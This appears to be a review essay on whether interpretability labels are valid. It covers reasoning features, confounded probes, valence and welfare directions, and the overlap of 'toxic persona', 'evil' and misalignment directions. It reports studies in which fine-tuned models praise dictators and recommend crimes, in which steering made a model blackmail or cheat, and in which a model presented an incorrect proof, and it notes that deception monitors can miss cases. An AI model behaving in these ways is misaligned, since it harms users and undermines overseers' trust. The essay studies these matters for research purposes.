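Steering could test the reasoning label, because amplifying a feature that contributes to reasoning might improve a model's answers. Ma and colleagues steered the larger Gemma model with the top three candidates from layer 22, adding each at twice its maximum activation.

| Feature | Mathematics competition (AIME) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
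| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract calls these changes minimal, which is wrong for two of the three features. The science questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. A score of 13.6 percent suggests the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. Steering this strongly along many other directions might do the same, so these results are weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning.

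Even an improvement would not have shown that the label was right. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for the word "wait" makes a model more likely to write "wait", and it may then check its work. The checking would come from behavior the model had already learned, and the feature would still represent only a word.

The same ambiguity affects experiments that switch features off. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses the name "Reasoning Monitor" in describing such features. When the researchers suppressed the most important ones, the model also became much worse at producing formal mathematical notation, and they concluded that reasoning and formatting share features. The features may instead mostly concern mathematical writing, and reasoning may suffer because the model can't write its steps down. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*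 (2026) follows McDermott's advice more closely. It calls one feature 4205, associates it with "procedural and evaluative language", warns that the feature also responds to common function words, and does not claim that it causes reasoning.

Ma and colleagues give evidence against calling a single feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on step-by-step text. They don't conclude that language models can't reason, or that sparse autoencoders can't represent anything about reasoning. A model's reasoning may depend on many features together, and some features may respond both to a cue and to the reasoning around it.

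### Two scores that classify equally well

Researchers choose the concept for a probe in advance, which they don't do for a feature. But they have known for years that a probe's accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model recognises the concept. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", where a good enough classifier could identify objects from activity in the retina, although the retina itself doesn't recognise objects. Researchers who tried to explain single neurons in BERT, an early language model, had a related problem. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest different concepts in different collections of texts.

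The retina example is about whether a system uses the information that a probe finds. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, raises a more basic problem, which is that a probe's score may not measure the concept even when it classifies perfectly. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it. Let $N$ be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises it. Now compare two scores:

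$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad \text{with } 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Every review that praises the service gets at least 1 from $s_2$, and every review that criticises it gets at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. With $\alpha$ at .6, the scores are:

| Service | Food | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | .6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |

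With either score, a cutoff of .8 perfectly separates good service from bad. Both have an AUROC of 1, which means that a review praising the service always scores higher than one criticising it (guessing would give .5). But improving the food raises $s_2$ by .6 and leaves $s_1$ unchanged. Calling both "the service score" could lead to a jingle fallacy, and no test of classification accuracy on these reviews could reveal the difference.

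### Editing only the food comments

Klein's remedy is to change the unwanted attribute, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score moves. This gives direct discriminant evidence.

For restaurant reviews, Klein used an existing collection in which people had rewritten real reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food. Two language models checked whether each edit had changed the opinion of the food and kept the opinion of the service the same. They accepted 86 of 210 edits. On a larger set of edits that people had labelled, 94 percent of those the models accepted were correct according to the human labels.

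Klein then trained 70 "service" probes of several common types on the internal activity of each of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Opinions of food and service agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews. The best Qwen probe reached an AUROC of .966, and nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best. Improving only the food comments raised these nine probes' service scores by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between good-service and bad-service reviews. For the eight Gemma probes equivalent to that model's best, scores rose by 25 to 63 percent of the gap.

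Convergent evidence would not have exposed the problem, because the scores of all the near-best probes moved as they should, by .84 to 1.19 of the gap, when the edits changed the service comments. Measuring accuracy on reviews where food and service disagreed would have exposed it. On those reviews, the near-best Qwen probes had AUROCs of only .44 to .69, so some did worse than guessing. Such reviews made up only a tenth of the ordinary test, so the overall figure stayed high.

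The effect was weaker in Klein's other settings. The table shows how far the unwanted attribute moved the scores of probes equivalent to the best one, as a share of the gap between classes.

| What the probe should detect | What the edit changed | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | .54–.83 | .25–.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | .09–.42 | .11–.33 |
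| Negative product review | First-person words such as "I" | .11–.22 | .06–.25 |
| Negative product review | Negations such as "not" | .03–.12 | .02–.11 |

Most of these effects are larger than what any small edit would produce, since swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved scores by only .01 to .06. The smallest negation effects, however, are no larger than that. Two other language models also judged 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, often because the edits had changed the strength of the opinion.

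The restaurant figures also come from a stronger correlation than the original reviews contain. In the original reviews, about 80 percent of those that praised the service also praised the food, and 73 percent of those that criticised the service also criticised the food. When Klein trained probes on reviews with 70 percent agreement, the near-best Qwen probes moved by .15 to .54 of the gap. A probe trained on ordinary reviews would probably fall between the two sets of results, which is still a large error for a probe called a service score. For the biographies, 90 percent agreement is realistic, since 85 percent of the surgeons were men and 91 percent of the nurses were women.

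### Changing the training data

In ordinary product reviews, negations are about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person words are equally common in both. But when Klein trained probes for negative reviews on data where negations and first-person words each agreed with the negative label 90 percent of the time, first-person words had the larger effect on the probes' scores. The probes had learned the correlations in their training data, whether or not those correlations existed elsewhere.

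This makes the problem easier to fix. When Klein trained probes on data in which the two attributes were uncorrelated, the average effect of the edits almost disappeared for biographies and product reviews, staying between -.08 and .08 of the gap. In the restaurant reviews it fell to between .02 and .28 for Qwen. The best AUROC there also fell, from .966 to .924. Part of that drop probably doesn't reflect worse detection of service quality, because the .966 came from test reviews in which the food comments helped to predict the service.

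An average near zero can hide errors that cancel out. Among Qwen's restaurant probes trained on uncorrelated data, the median average shift was .07, but individual reviews typically shifted by .25 in one direction or the other. The likely reason is that the model represents opinions about service and food in similar ways. Their directions had a cosine of .65 to .83, so a shift along one also produces a shift along the other.

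Researchers who can't collect uncorrelated data can still choose among the probes they have. For Qwen's restaurant reviews, the most accurate probe moved by an average of .69 of the gap. Choosing the probe that did best on reviews where food and service disagreed reduced this to .54, and adding probes that ignore the main direction for food reduced it to .34. Neither change lowered the AUROC by more than about .01.

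These methods all require someone to think of the unwanted attribute first. Klein tested food but not, for example, review length or meal price, and a probe that passes one such test may fail another. The study also covers only simple linear probes on two fairly small models. Klein recommends that anyone who claims to measure a concept name the most plausible alternatives and test each one, which is roughly what psychologists expect from a new questionnaire.

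### When a wrong label does little harm

A probe that tracks a correlated cue can still be useful. A restaurant chain could use Klein's most accurate probe (AUROC .966) to find complaints about service, as long as future reviews resemble the old ones. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses features to predict whether a step in a model's reasoning is correct, then uses those predictions to improve the model's answers. If some turn of phrase reliably accompanies mistakes, this works whatever the features represent. Ma and colleagues likewise say their candidates may be useful for controlling a model even if "reasoning" is the wrong name for them.

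These uses depend on the cue and the concept remaining correlated. In the extreme case, a "service" probe responds only to food. While food and service agree in 90 percent of reviews, the probe is right 90 percent of the time. If the chain then hires better cooks but keeps the same waiters, agreement might fall to 50 percent, and the probe would be no more accurate than a coin toss.

A misleading label also causes harm when a decision should depend only on the named concept. If the chain based bonuses on the service score, waiters would lose money when the soup was cold. An "occupation" score that changes when "he" becomes "she" would be a poor way to check whether a recruitment system treats men and women alike, even if it classified nearly every biography correctly.

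Monitoring a model for deception is even harder, because the most important cases may look unlike the training examples. *Case Study*, a page from a project on the validity of interpretability research, notes that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature also responds to sarcasm or fiction. That check would reveal false alarms, but missed cases are more dangerous. A probe that relies on a cue in its training texts will tend to miss deception that lacks the cue, and a second probe trained on the same texts may well miss the same cases.

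Even a feature that predicts behaviour well may be of little use for changing it. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that one feature of a Qwen model predicted a type of response, which the paper calls resistance, with an AUROC of .83. Intervening on the feature changed only about three answers in a hundred. The researchers infer that many directions carry the response and that this feature only indicates it. "Resistance" may be a fair name for what the feature predicts, but someone who assumed that the feature caused the response would expect the intervention to change far more answers.

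## A direction called valence

If a restaurant probe has the wrong name, some waiters might lose their bonuses. Researchers now use names such as "desperation", "pain" and "welfare" for directions in language models, and a wrong name there could affect whether people believe that a model can suffer.

Models often write as if they had emotions, even though developers rarely train them to. For example, *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* notes that Gemma 3 acts more and more frustrated when users keep rejecting its answers. Researchers who look for the cause inside the network tend to name what they find after the emotion. At the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". The word "functionally" limits the claim to what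 these states do in the model and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains why such names matter. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, so joy has positive valence and grief has negative valence. Many philosophers think any being with pleasant or unpleasant experiences has interests that people ought to consider. The concern is also practical, since nobody would want a system prone to something like panic to work in a hospital, whether or not it felt the panic.

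### Emotion, welfare and pain as labels

Two studies from 2026 did much to establish these labels. As Williams describes, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on short stories about characters with one of 171 emotions. They made a direction for each emotion by taking the average activity on its stories and subtracting the average on the other stories. The main dimension on which these directions differed correlated .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and adding the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task. In the other study, *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained models on a maze of emoji without emotional associations, rewarding one emoji and punishing another. The directions for rewarded and punished moves were nearly opposite. Steering with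 the punishment direction on unrelated tasks made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers and refuse more requests, even if they had never trained on the maze. Han and colleagues inferred that training had recruited an existing "functional welfare axis". The conference abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, defines this axis as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

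Neither group claims that models feel anything. But "welfare" usually means more than progress towards a goal, and a reader who assumes the usual meaning commits a jingle fallacy.

There may be jangles here too. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the model Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the current approach is to complete the task. Like the welfare axis, it affects the model's confidence and is linked to backtracking, which suggests the two names may refer to much the same thing. *The Pain Axis* (2026) and *AI Wellbeing*, which reports "functional pleasure and pain", add further names. However, Williams reports a cosine of only .12 between the welfare axis and the main dimension of the emotion directions. That is more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. Evidence that one of these directions represents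 valence is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### A maze with an unavoidable wind

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the valence label with their own maze. The model makes 15 moves on an 11-by-11 grid and sees only text messages describing its location and the neighbouring tiles. One kind of tile adds 15 points and another subtracts 15. At some point a wind carries the model to one of these tiles, whatever it does.

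In half of the runs, the model receives the warning "In 3 steps a strong wind will carry you to", followed by the symbol of the destination tile. The other runs have the same wind but no warning. After landing, the model may also receive a report of the change in its score, as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence. Two runs can therefore end on the same tile with the same report and differ only in whether the model was warned.

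To find the direction, Li and colleagues took the average activity just after a good landing and subtracted the average after a bad one. A run's position along this direction is its readout. They computed directions on some maze layouts and tested them on others. If the readout tracked only how good the outcome was, four tests should have come out as follows:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
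| Report the score in words instead of numbers | Good and bad outcomes remain equally far apart |
| Leave out the announcement | Good and bad outcomes remain equally far apart |
| Follow the readout over time, and compare it with future reward | The gap opens at the announcement and widens as the wind approaches; the readout helps predict the reward still to come |
| Add the direction, then remove it | Adding it changes the model's moves; removing it weakens the effect of the announcement |

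The first test looks for convergent evidence and the second for discriminant evidence.

### The same outcome with and without a warning

Li and colleagues measured how much of a direction's above-chance accuracy survived a change of conditions:

$$\text{signal retained} = \frac{\text{AUROC in the new condition} - .5}{\text{AUROC in the original condition} - .5}$$

For example, a direction computed from numeric reports in Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of .670 on numeric reports and .648 on verbal ones. Measured above the chance level of .5, it retained .87 of the signal (.148/.170). The last two columns of the table give the AUROC for directions tested on the same kind of run they came from, always with a numeric report.

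| Model | Retained, numeric to verbal | Retained, announced to unannounced | AUROC, announced | AUROC, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | .87 | .24 | .830 | .670 |
| Qwen3-8B | .87 | .30 | .827 | .692 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.61 | .34 | .751 | .579 |
| GPT-oss-20B | .97 | .55 | .886 | .942 |

The direction passes the first test reasonably well. Gemma's 1.61 is high only because its numeric signal was so weak (.579). The direction retained less going from verbal to numeric reports, between .37 and .88, but the readout clearly doesn't depend on one wording.

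The valence direction fails the second test. Information about the outcome was available to the models in every case, since they correctly answered every checking question about whether the score had risen or fallen. Yet a direction extracted from announced runs retained only .24 to .55 of its signal in unannounced runs.

These low figures have two causes. The first is that outcomes in the three smaller models are harder to read from unannounced runs, even with a direction made for those runs. In Qwen3-4B such a direction reaches .670 and the direction from announced runs reaches .580, which is .47 of the available signal instead of .24. By the same standard, the change from numeric to verbal reports retains .57 instead of .87, because a direction made for verbal reports reaches .758. The contrast between the two tests is then much smaller, and in Gemma it disappears. The second cause, that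 the direction from announced runs transfers poorly, is clearer in GPT-oss-20B. Its unannounced outcomes are easy to read (.942), but the direction from announced runs reaches only .711 on them, so the model seems to represent the outcome differently when there was a warning.

Both causes are evidence against the direction being a readout of the outcome alone. But announced runs also mention the good or bad tile one more time, which could explain some of the difference more simply. A direction computed from these runs may partly respond to that earlier mention, much as a "service" probe responds to comments about food.

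Li and colleagues also edited the transcripts, replacing the announcement of a good tile with that of a bad one, or the reverse, and leaving everything else unchanged. In Qwen3-4B, this removed 109 percent of the average gap between good and bad outcomes one turn after the wind, so the gap slightly reversed. Swapping the sentence that reported the landing place removed only 18 percent.

This is weaker evidence against the valence label than it appears. The edited runs had no score report, and the landing sentence gave only coordinates, so only the announcement indicated which kind of tile the model would reach. A direction that tracked the model's estimate of how good the outcome was would also reverse when the announcement changed. Making the same edit in runs with an explicit score report would be a better test.

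### Anticipation and future reward

The results over time were mixed. In Qwen3-4B, the readout separated good from bad as soon as the announcement arrived, and its accuracy then stayed flat until the wind. The gap between the average good and bad readouts kept growing, by .15 standard deviations over the three turns. One would expect this growth if the readout tracked a quantity that gives near rewards more weight than distant ones. The gap also grew in Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B, but in Gemma it shrank by .67 standard deviations.

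Li and colleagues then tried to predict the model's expected reward over the rest of the maze. They had decided in advance that the direction should account for at least 10 percent of the variance their prediction explained. It accounted for less than 4 percent in all four models. "Expected reward" would therefore be a poor name for the direction in models that have not trained on the maze.

### Steering with a direction and relying on it

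*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes steering as a causality test for probes. Steering shows that a direction can change what a model does, but not that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

Suppose a bad announcement shifts a model's activity by one unit along each of ten directions, and the model turns back if the total shift exceeds five units. Adding six units along one direction makes the model turn back, so steering works. But if a researcher removes that direction after a real announcement, the other nine directions still contribute nine units, and the model still turns back.

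Something like this may happen in the maze. Li and colleagues measured how far a bad announcement normally moves Qwen3-4B along the valence direction, then added a push of that size in runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8 percent of the model's moves, less than a tenth of the roughly 41 percent that a real bad announcement changed. Equally large pushes along random directions changed at most 1 percent, while a push six times as large along the valence direction changed about half.

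Removing the direction made even less difference. The model moved differently after good and bad announcements on 31.3 percent of turns before removal and 30.3 percent after. Removing similar directions at three layers reduced a related measure by only 2 percent. The model therefore depends very little on this direction at the places Li and colleagues tested. They intervened only at the last token before each move, so the model could have recovered the information from earlier tokens or used the direction at other layers.

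Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a sharper version of the same gap. They trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose, then added the probe's direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. Depending on the sign, the model chose the first task about 1 or 99 percent of the time. But when they removed the direction from every token, 98 to 99 percent of the model's choices stayed the same. Oddly, removing a random direction changed more choices, which suggests that the choice depends on many directions at once.

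In the much larger model Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar probe's predictions correlated .946 with the model's preferences, but steering moved the model's choices by only about 6 percentage points. Like the "resistance" feature, the probe predicted accurately without giving much control. The experiment was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering a single direction tends to work less well in models of that design.

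Successful steering can't establish that a model avoids bad tiles because of a negative valence state. Qwen3-4B would avoid them almost as well without the direction called valence.

### What changes after maze training

The welfare axis came from models trained on a maze, so Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the settings Han and colleagues had released. The new model's reward and punishment directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of −.948, almost the same as the −.947 in the original study.

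| Measure in Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction's share of the explained variance in future reward | 3–4% | 30–38% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect after removal at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Signal retained, announced to unannounced | .24 | .40 |
| Gap removed by swapping the announcement | 109% | 70% |

"Expected reward" describes the direction much better after training than before, though the whole prediction still explained only 26 to 29 percent of the variance in future reward. The model also came to rely on the direction more. The AUROC was still higher for announced outcomes (.890) than for unannounced ones (.693).

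One result is more favorable to the welfare axis. When Li and colleagues extracted a direction using Han and colleagues' procedure, it retained .75 of its signal from announced to unannounced runs after training, up from .22 before. This held at the last token of the prompt but not at the token for the move. All of these changes come from one training run, and a second run with different settings produced smaller changes.

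### Which human construct fits the name

The maze results refute the label "valence" if the word means only how good an outcome is. But people's feelings about an outcome also depend on what they expected. Someone who expected a £2,000 bonus may be disappointed by £1,000, while a colleague who expected nothing is delighted. Li and colleagues point to theories on which valence depends on expectations or on how someone appraises an event, and accept that their results are compatible with these theories.

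A theory compatible with any effect of history gains little support from the discovery of one. It would need to predict which effect occurs. If the readout tracked only surprise, for instance, a direction from announced runs could hardly separate good outcomes from bad, because the outcomes had been announced in advance. But such directions reached AUROCs of .75 to .89. If surprise only made feelings stronger, unannounced outcomes should be further apart than announced ones. That would fit GPT-oss-20B, but in the other three models the announced outcomes were easier to tell apart.

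Expectations give less support to the definition of welfare as progress towards a goal. Fifteen points bring the model equally close to a high score whether or not a message announced them, so a readout of progress should not depend on the announcement once the model knows its score.

The direction might also represent a judgement that something is good, which is different from a pleasant state. Williams gives the example of a chess player who tracks who is winning without feeling much about it. The emotion directions raise a similar doubt, because the model uses the same ones for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. A direction that is active whenever anyone in a text is afraid looks more like a representation of the concept of fear than a state of fear in the model.

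Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the emotion directions track situations, such as running out of options, that people happen to describe in emotional words. Two findings fit this reading. Steering with "desperate" made Claude cheat more without sounding desperate. When a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, failed to prove something unprovable, its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readouts rose as it presented an incorrect proof. But people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe to be correct, so the second finding is weak evidence against the emotional label.

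The best case for the name "valence" comes from behaviour. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then steered the model towards positive or negative valence while it reread its passages about one of the places. After switching the steering off, they asked it to choose where to continue. The text was identical in every condition, so only the stored internal activity could affect the choice. Models tended to prefer a place with positive steering and avoid one with negative steering, and the effect was robust in five of the seven models. One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had tools for changing its own steering. It regularly removed negative steering, more often than it removed random directions, but it did not tend to add positive steering.

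Williams says that earlier studies had failed to test actions that remove an unpleasant state, as a person does by taking a painkiller. However, Berg and Kaiser found that the effect on choice was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The steering seems to have marked the place as good or bad, as a restaurant review might, without recording how the visit felt to the model.

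The maze study covers four fairly small models and one task with two outcomes. Because the wind is unavoidable, the study can't show whether a model would work to escape a bad outcome, which is how biologists often identify unpleasant states in animals. Its results may not carry over to the emotion directions in Claude, which came from stories. But they do give a reason for caution about using a valence readout to monitor a model's welfare. A lower readout in one conversation than in another may mean that the outcome was worse, or that the model was told about the same outcome at a different time.

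## Toxic persona, evil and misalignment: possibly one direction under several names

Within about two months in mid-2025, three teams each reported an internal cause for the same strange behaviour in language models. OpenAI called its cause a "toxic persona", researchers at Anthropic called theirs an "evil" persona, and a third group called theirs a misalignment direction. If all three found the same direction, treating them as separate causes is a jangle fallacy.

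### Emergent misalignment

The behaviour appears after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about other subjects. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". The models misbehaved in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a longer list of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

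Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

They suggest that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including nasty ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other bad habits.

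### How each team found its direction

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activity from GPT-4o's middle layer. They measured how much each feature's activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 features that rose most. Ten had a strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model a persona. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

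Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic started from a named trait and worked with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen's team calculated the "evil" persona vector by subtracting a model's average activity under instructions to be kind from its average activity under instructions to be evil. Steering with such a vector makes a model express the trait, and narrow fine-tuning shifts models along it.

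Anna Soligo and colleagues took a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and subtracted its average activity on good answers from its average activity on bad ones. Adding the resulting direction to the ordinary model made it misaligned, and removing it from models fine-tuned on other data made them behave better. Directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above .8 with each other.

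One of these procedures compares a model before and after training, another compares two sets of instructions, and the third compares two sets of answers. The constructs may differ too. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts a persona vector for "evil", includes a definition of it that requires "malice and hatred", but someone can give terrible medical advice through carelessness.

Later authors have used the names loosely. *Concept Influence* (2026) groups the OpenAI and Anthropic directions together as "persona vectors". Drake and Eberstadt (2026) combine two of the names to label their own direction in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. Sharing a name is not evidence that the directions are the same, and having different names is not evidence that they differ.

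### How close is close enough

Researchers can test whether two directions are the same by measuring the angle between them, comparing how the model behaves when steered along each, and removing one to see whether the other still has its effect.

In a space of $d$ dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about .016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. A cosine of .30 is 19 times as large, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other is the square of the cosine, so a cosine of .30 means that they share 9 percent and the other 91 percent is unshared.

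Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because quite different concepts may share some of a model's dimensions. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for a reckless persona and another for writing style. The two sets overlapped by 18 percent, compared with about 0.16 percent expected by chance, even though recklessness and style are clearly different concepts.

Noise makes directions look further apart than they are, just as random error lowers the correlation between two questionnaires. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, the correction psychologists use for correlations also works for cosines, with reliability replaced by the cosine between two estimates of the same direction made from separate data. If that reliability is .80 for one direction and .90 for the other, an observed cosine of .30 between them is corrected to .35, which still leaves about seven eighths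 of the squared length unshared.

For comparison, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed directions for compassion and honesty by two standard methods in two models. The two methods' directions had average cosines of .94 to .99 for three of the four pairs of attribute and model, and .80 for the fourth. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for one behaviour computed with different hints in the prompt had average cosines of .71 to .88 in three models. Two directions for the same attribute in the same model should probably have a cosine between .71 and .99.

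### Why steering and removal are needed too

Similar effects under steering are weak evidence that two directions are the same. Turning off the heating and opening a window, for example, both cool a room. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for roles such as "skeptic" worked about as well as a vector built to control sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None of the role vectors had a cosine similarity above .17 with that vector.

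Many directions also control emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open-weight models, and that steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports reducing misalignment by strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened.

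A stricter test compares the kinds of misbehaviour each direction causes. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature, it recommended more illegal acts but did not make more factual errors, whereas a feature they labelled "sarcasm/satire" did cause factual errors. The ten features' directions were more alike than random ones but clearly not equivalent. The different names were therefore justified here.

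Removing directions from a model can distinguish their effects even when they overlap. To extract persona directions, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and the other cautious. Removing the main directions of difference throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. But these directions had an average cosine of .565 with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so the removal may have worked only by disrupting that character. Nadaf therefore subtracted the part that the persona directions shared with the assistant direction and repeated the experiment with the remainder. Misaligned answers still fell to zero, so removing the shared part was not necessary.

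The model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and it may have lost the ability to represent any bad character. The result therefore does not show that the remaining directions represent only misalignment.

Removing a direction from a model that is already misaligned is harder to interpret. When Nadaf did this, it eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. As with the valence direction, a model may have other routes to the same behaviour, so an effect can survive the removal of a second direction even if the two are related. It helps to compare the result with the effect of removing the model's own direction.

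### Comparisons within one model

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They trained one dictionary jointly on an original model and its fine-tuned version, which makes it easier to find features that fine-tuning changed. In Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, one feature controlled most of the misalignment. They labelled it "toxic persona", and steering with it also caused misaligned behaviour in the original model. They then computed an evil persona vector using Chen's method.

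Of the 17,920 features in the dictionary, this one was closest to the persona directions, but its cosine with them was only about .17. The paper gives .171 for a "toxic" persona and .175 for a "refusal" persona, without explaining how either relates to the evil vector. The best match among that many random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically be about .07, so the resemblance is probably real, but the directions share only 3 percent of their squared length. Noise alone could reduce the cosine between identical directions to .17 only if two fresh estimates of the same direction agreed that poorly, and the other studies found agreement of .71 or more. Kassem and colleagues say their result supports alignment with known persona directions, but an angle of 80 degrees is weak alignment.

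Even the name "misalignment direction" may refer to several directions. Li and colleagues (not the group that ran the maze study) repeated Soligo's procedure on models fine-tuned on different data. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | .77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Risky financial advice and insecure code | .18 |
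| Olmo-3.1-32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | .80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | .46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic tastes written as code | −.12 |

Training data written as ordinary conversation gave similar directions, as Soligo and colleagues had found, but data written as code gave different ones. The .46 is especially informative because both datasets had the same medical content. Some of what the procedure extracts may therefore reflect the data's format, just as an "anger" direction may partly reflect capital letters.

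Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, while removing the direction extracted from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. The two directions were clearly not interchangeable. The insecure-code direction may be mostly noise, since code data tends to produce less misalignment and so fewer bad answers to average, but removing a single random direction from thousands should change little. The study reports no random-direction control for this experiment, so the explanation remains uncertain.

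The study's case against an evil persona is less convincing. Fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts that resembled their training data, with an average correlation of −.745 between distance from the data and "evilness". The average was −.082 for models that were only instructed to be evil, and Li and colleagues concluded from this difference that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the −.082 average includes correlations of −.663 for Olmo and +.693 for Gemma. The instructed Olmo model behaved much like the fine-tuned one, which had a correlation of −.645.

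How fine-tuned models describe themselves also suggests that "persona" is too simple a word. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96 to 100 percent of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers.

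In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for the model's assessment of itself were nearly perpendicular in every model. An evil vector computed from role-playing instructions might combine the two directions. But classifiers for harmful behaviour trained on one of these models worked well on the others, which supports Soligo's claim of a common representation for at least some of what the models share.

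None of these studies compares all three original kinds of direction in one model, so the question remains unsettled. The cosine of .17 makes it unlikely that the evil vector and the main misalignment feature in Qwen2.5-7B are one direction, but it comes from a brief check in an appendix. A better test is feasible because Qwen2.5-7B is open, and misaligned versions of it and sparse autoencoders for it already exist. Researchers could estimate all three directions at the same layer, each twice from separate data, and then remove each one while steering with the others.

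### When a larger dictionary splits a feature

A similar problem arises within a single dictionary. Autoencoders with more features tend to divide a broad concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from roughly 18,000 features to about 114,000, the one or two features that controlled misalignment became about six. Each was associated with a distinct kind of harmful behaviour, and steering each one still had an effect.

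A broad direction can have a low cosine with one of its own parts. If it is the sum of six equally strong, mutually perpendicular parts, each part has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{6}$, or .41, with the whole. A cosine of .17 would correspond to about 35 such parts. The evil vector and the toxic persona feature could therefore be related in the same way as conscientiousness and one of its facets.

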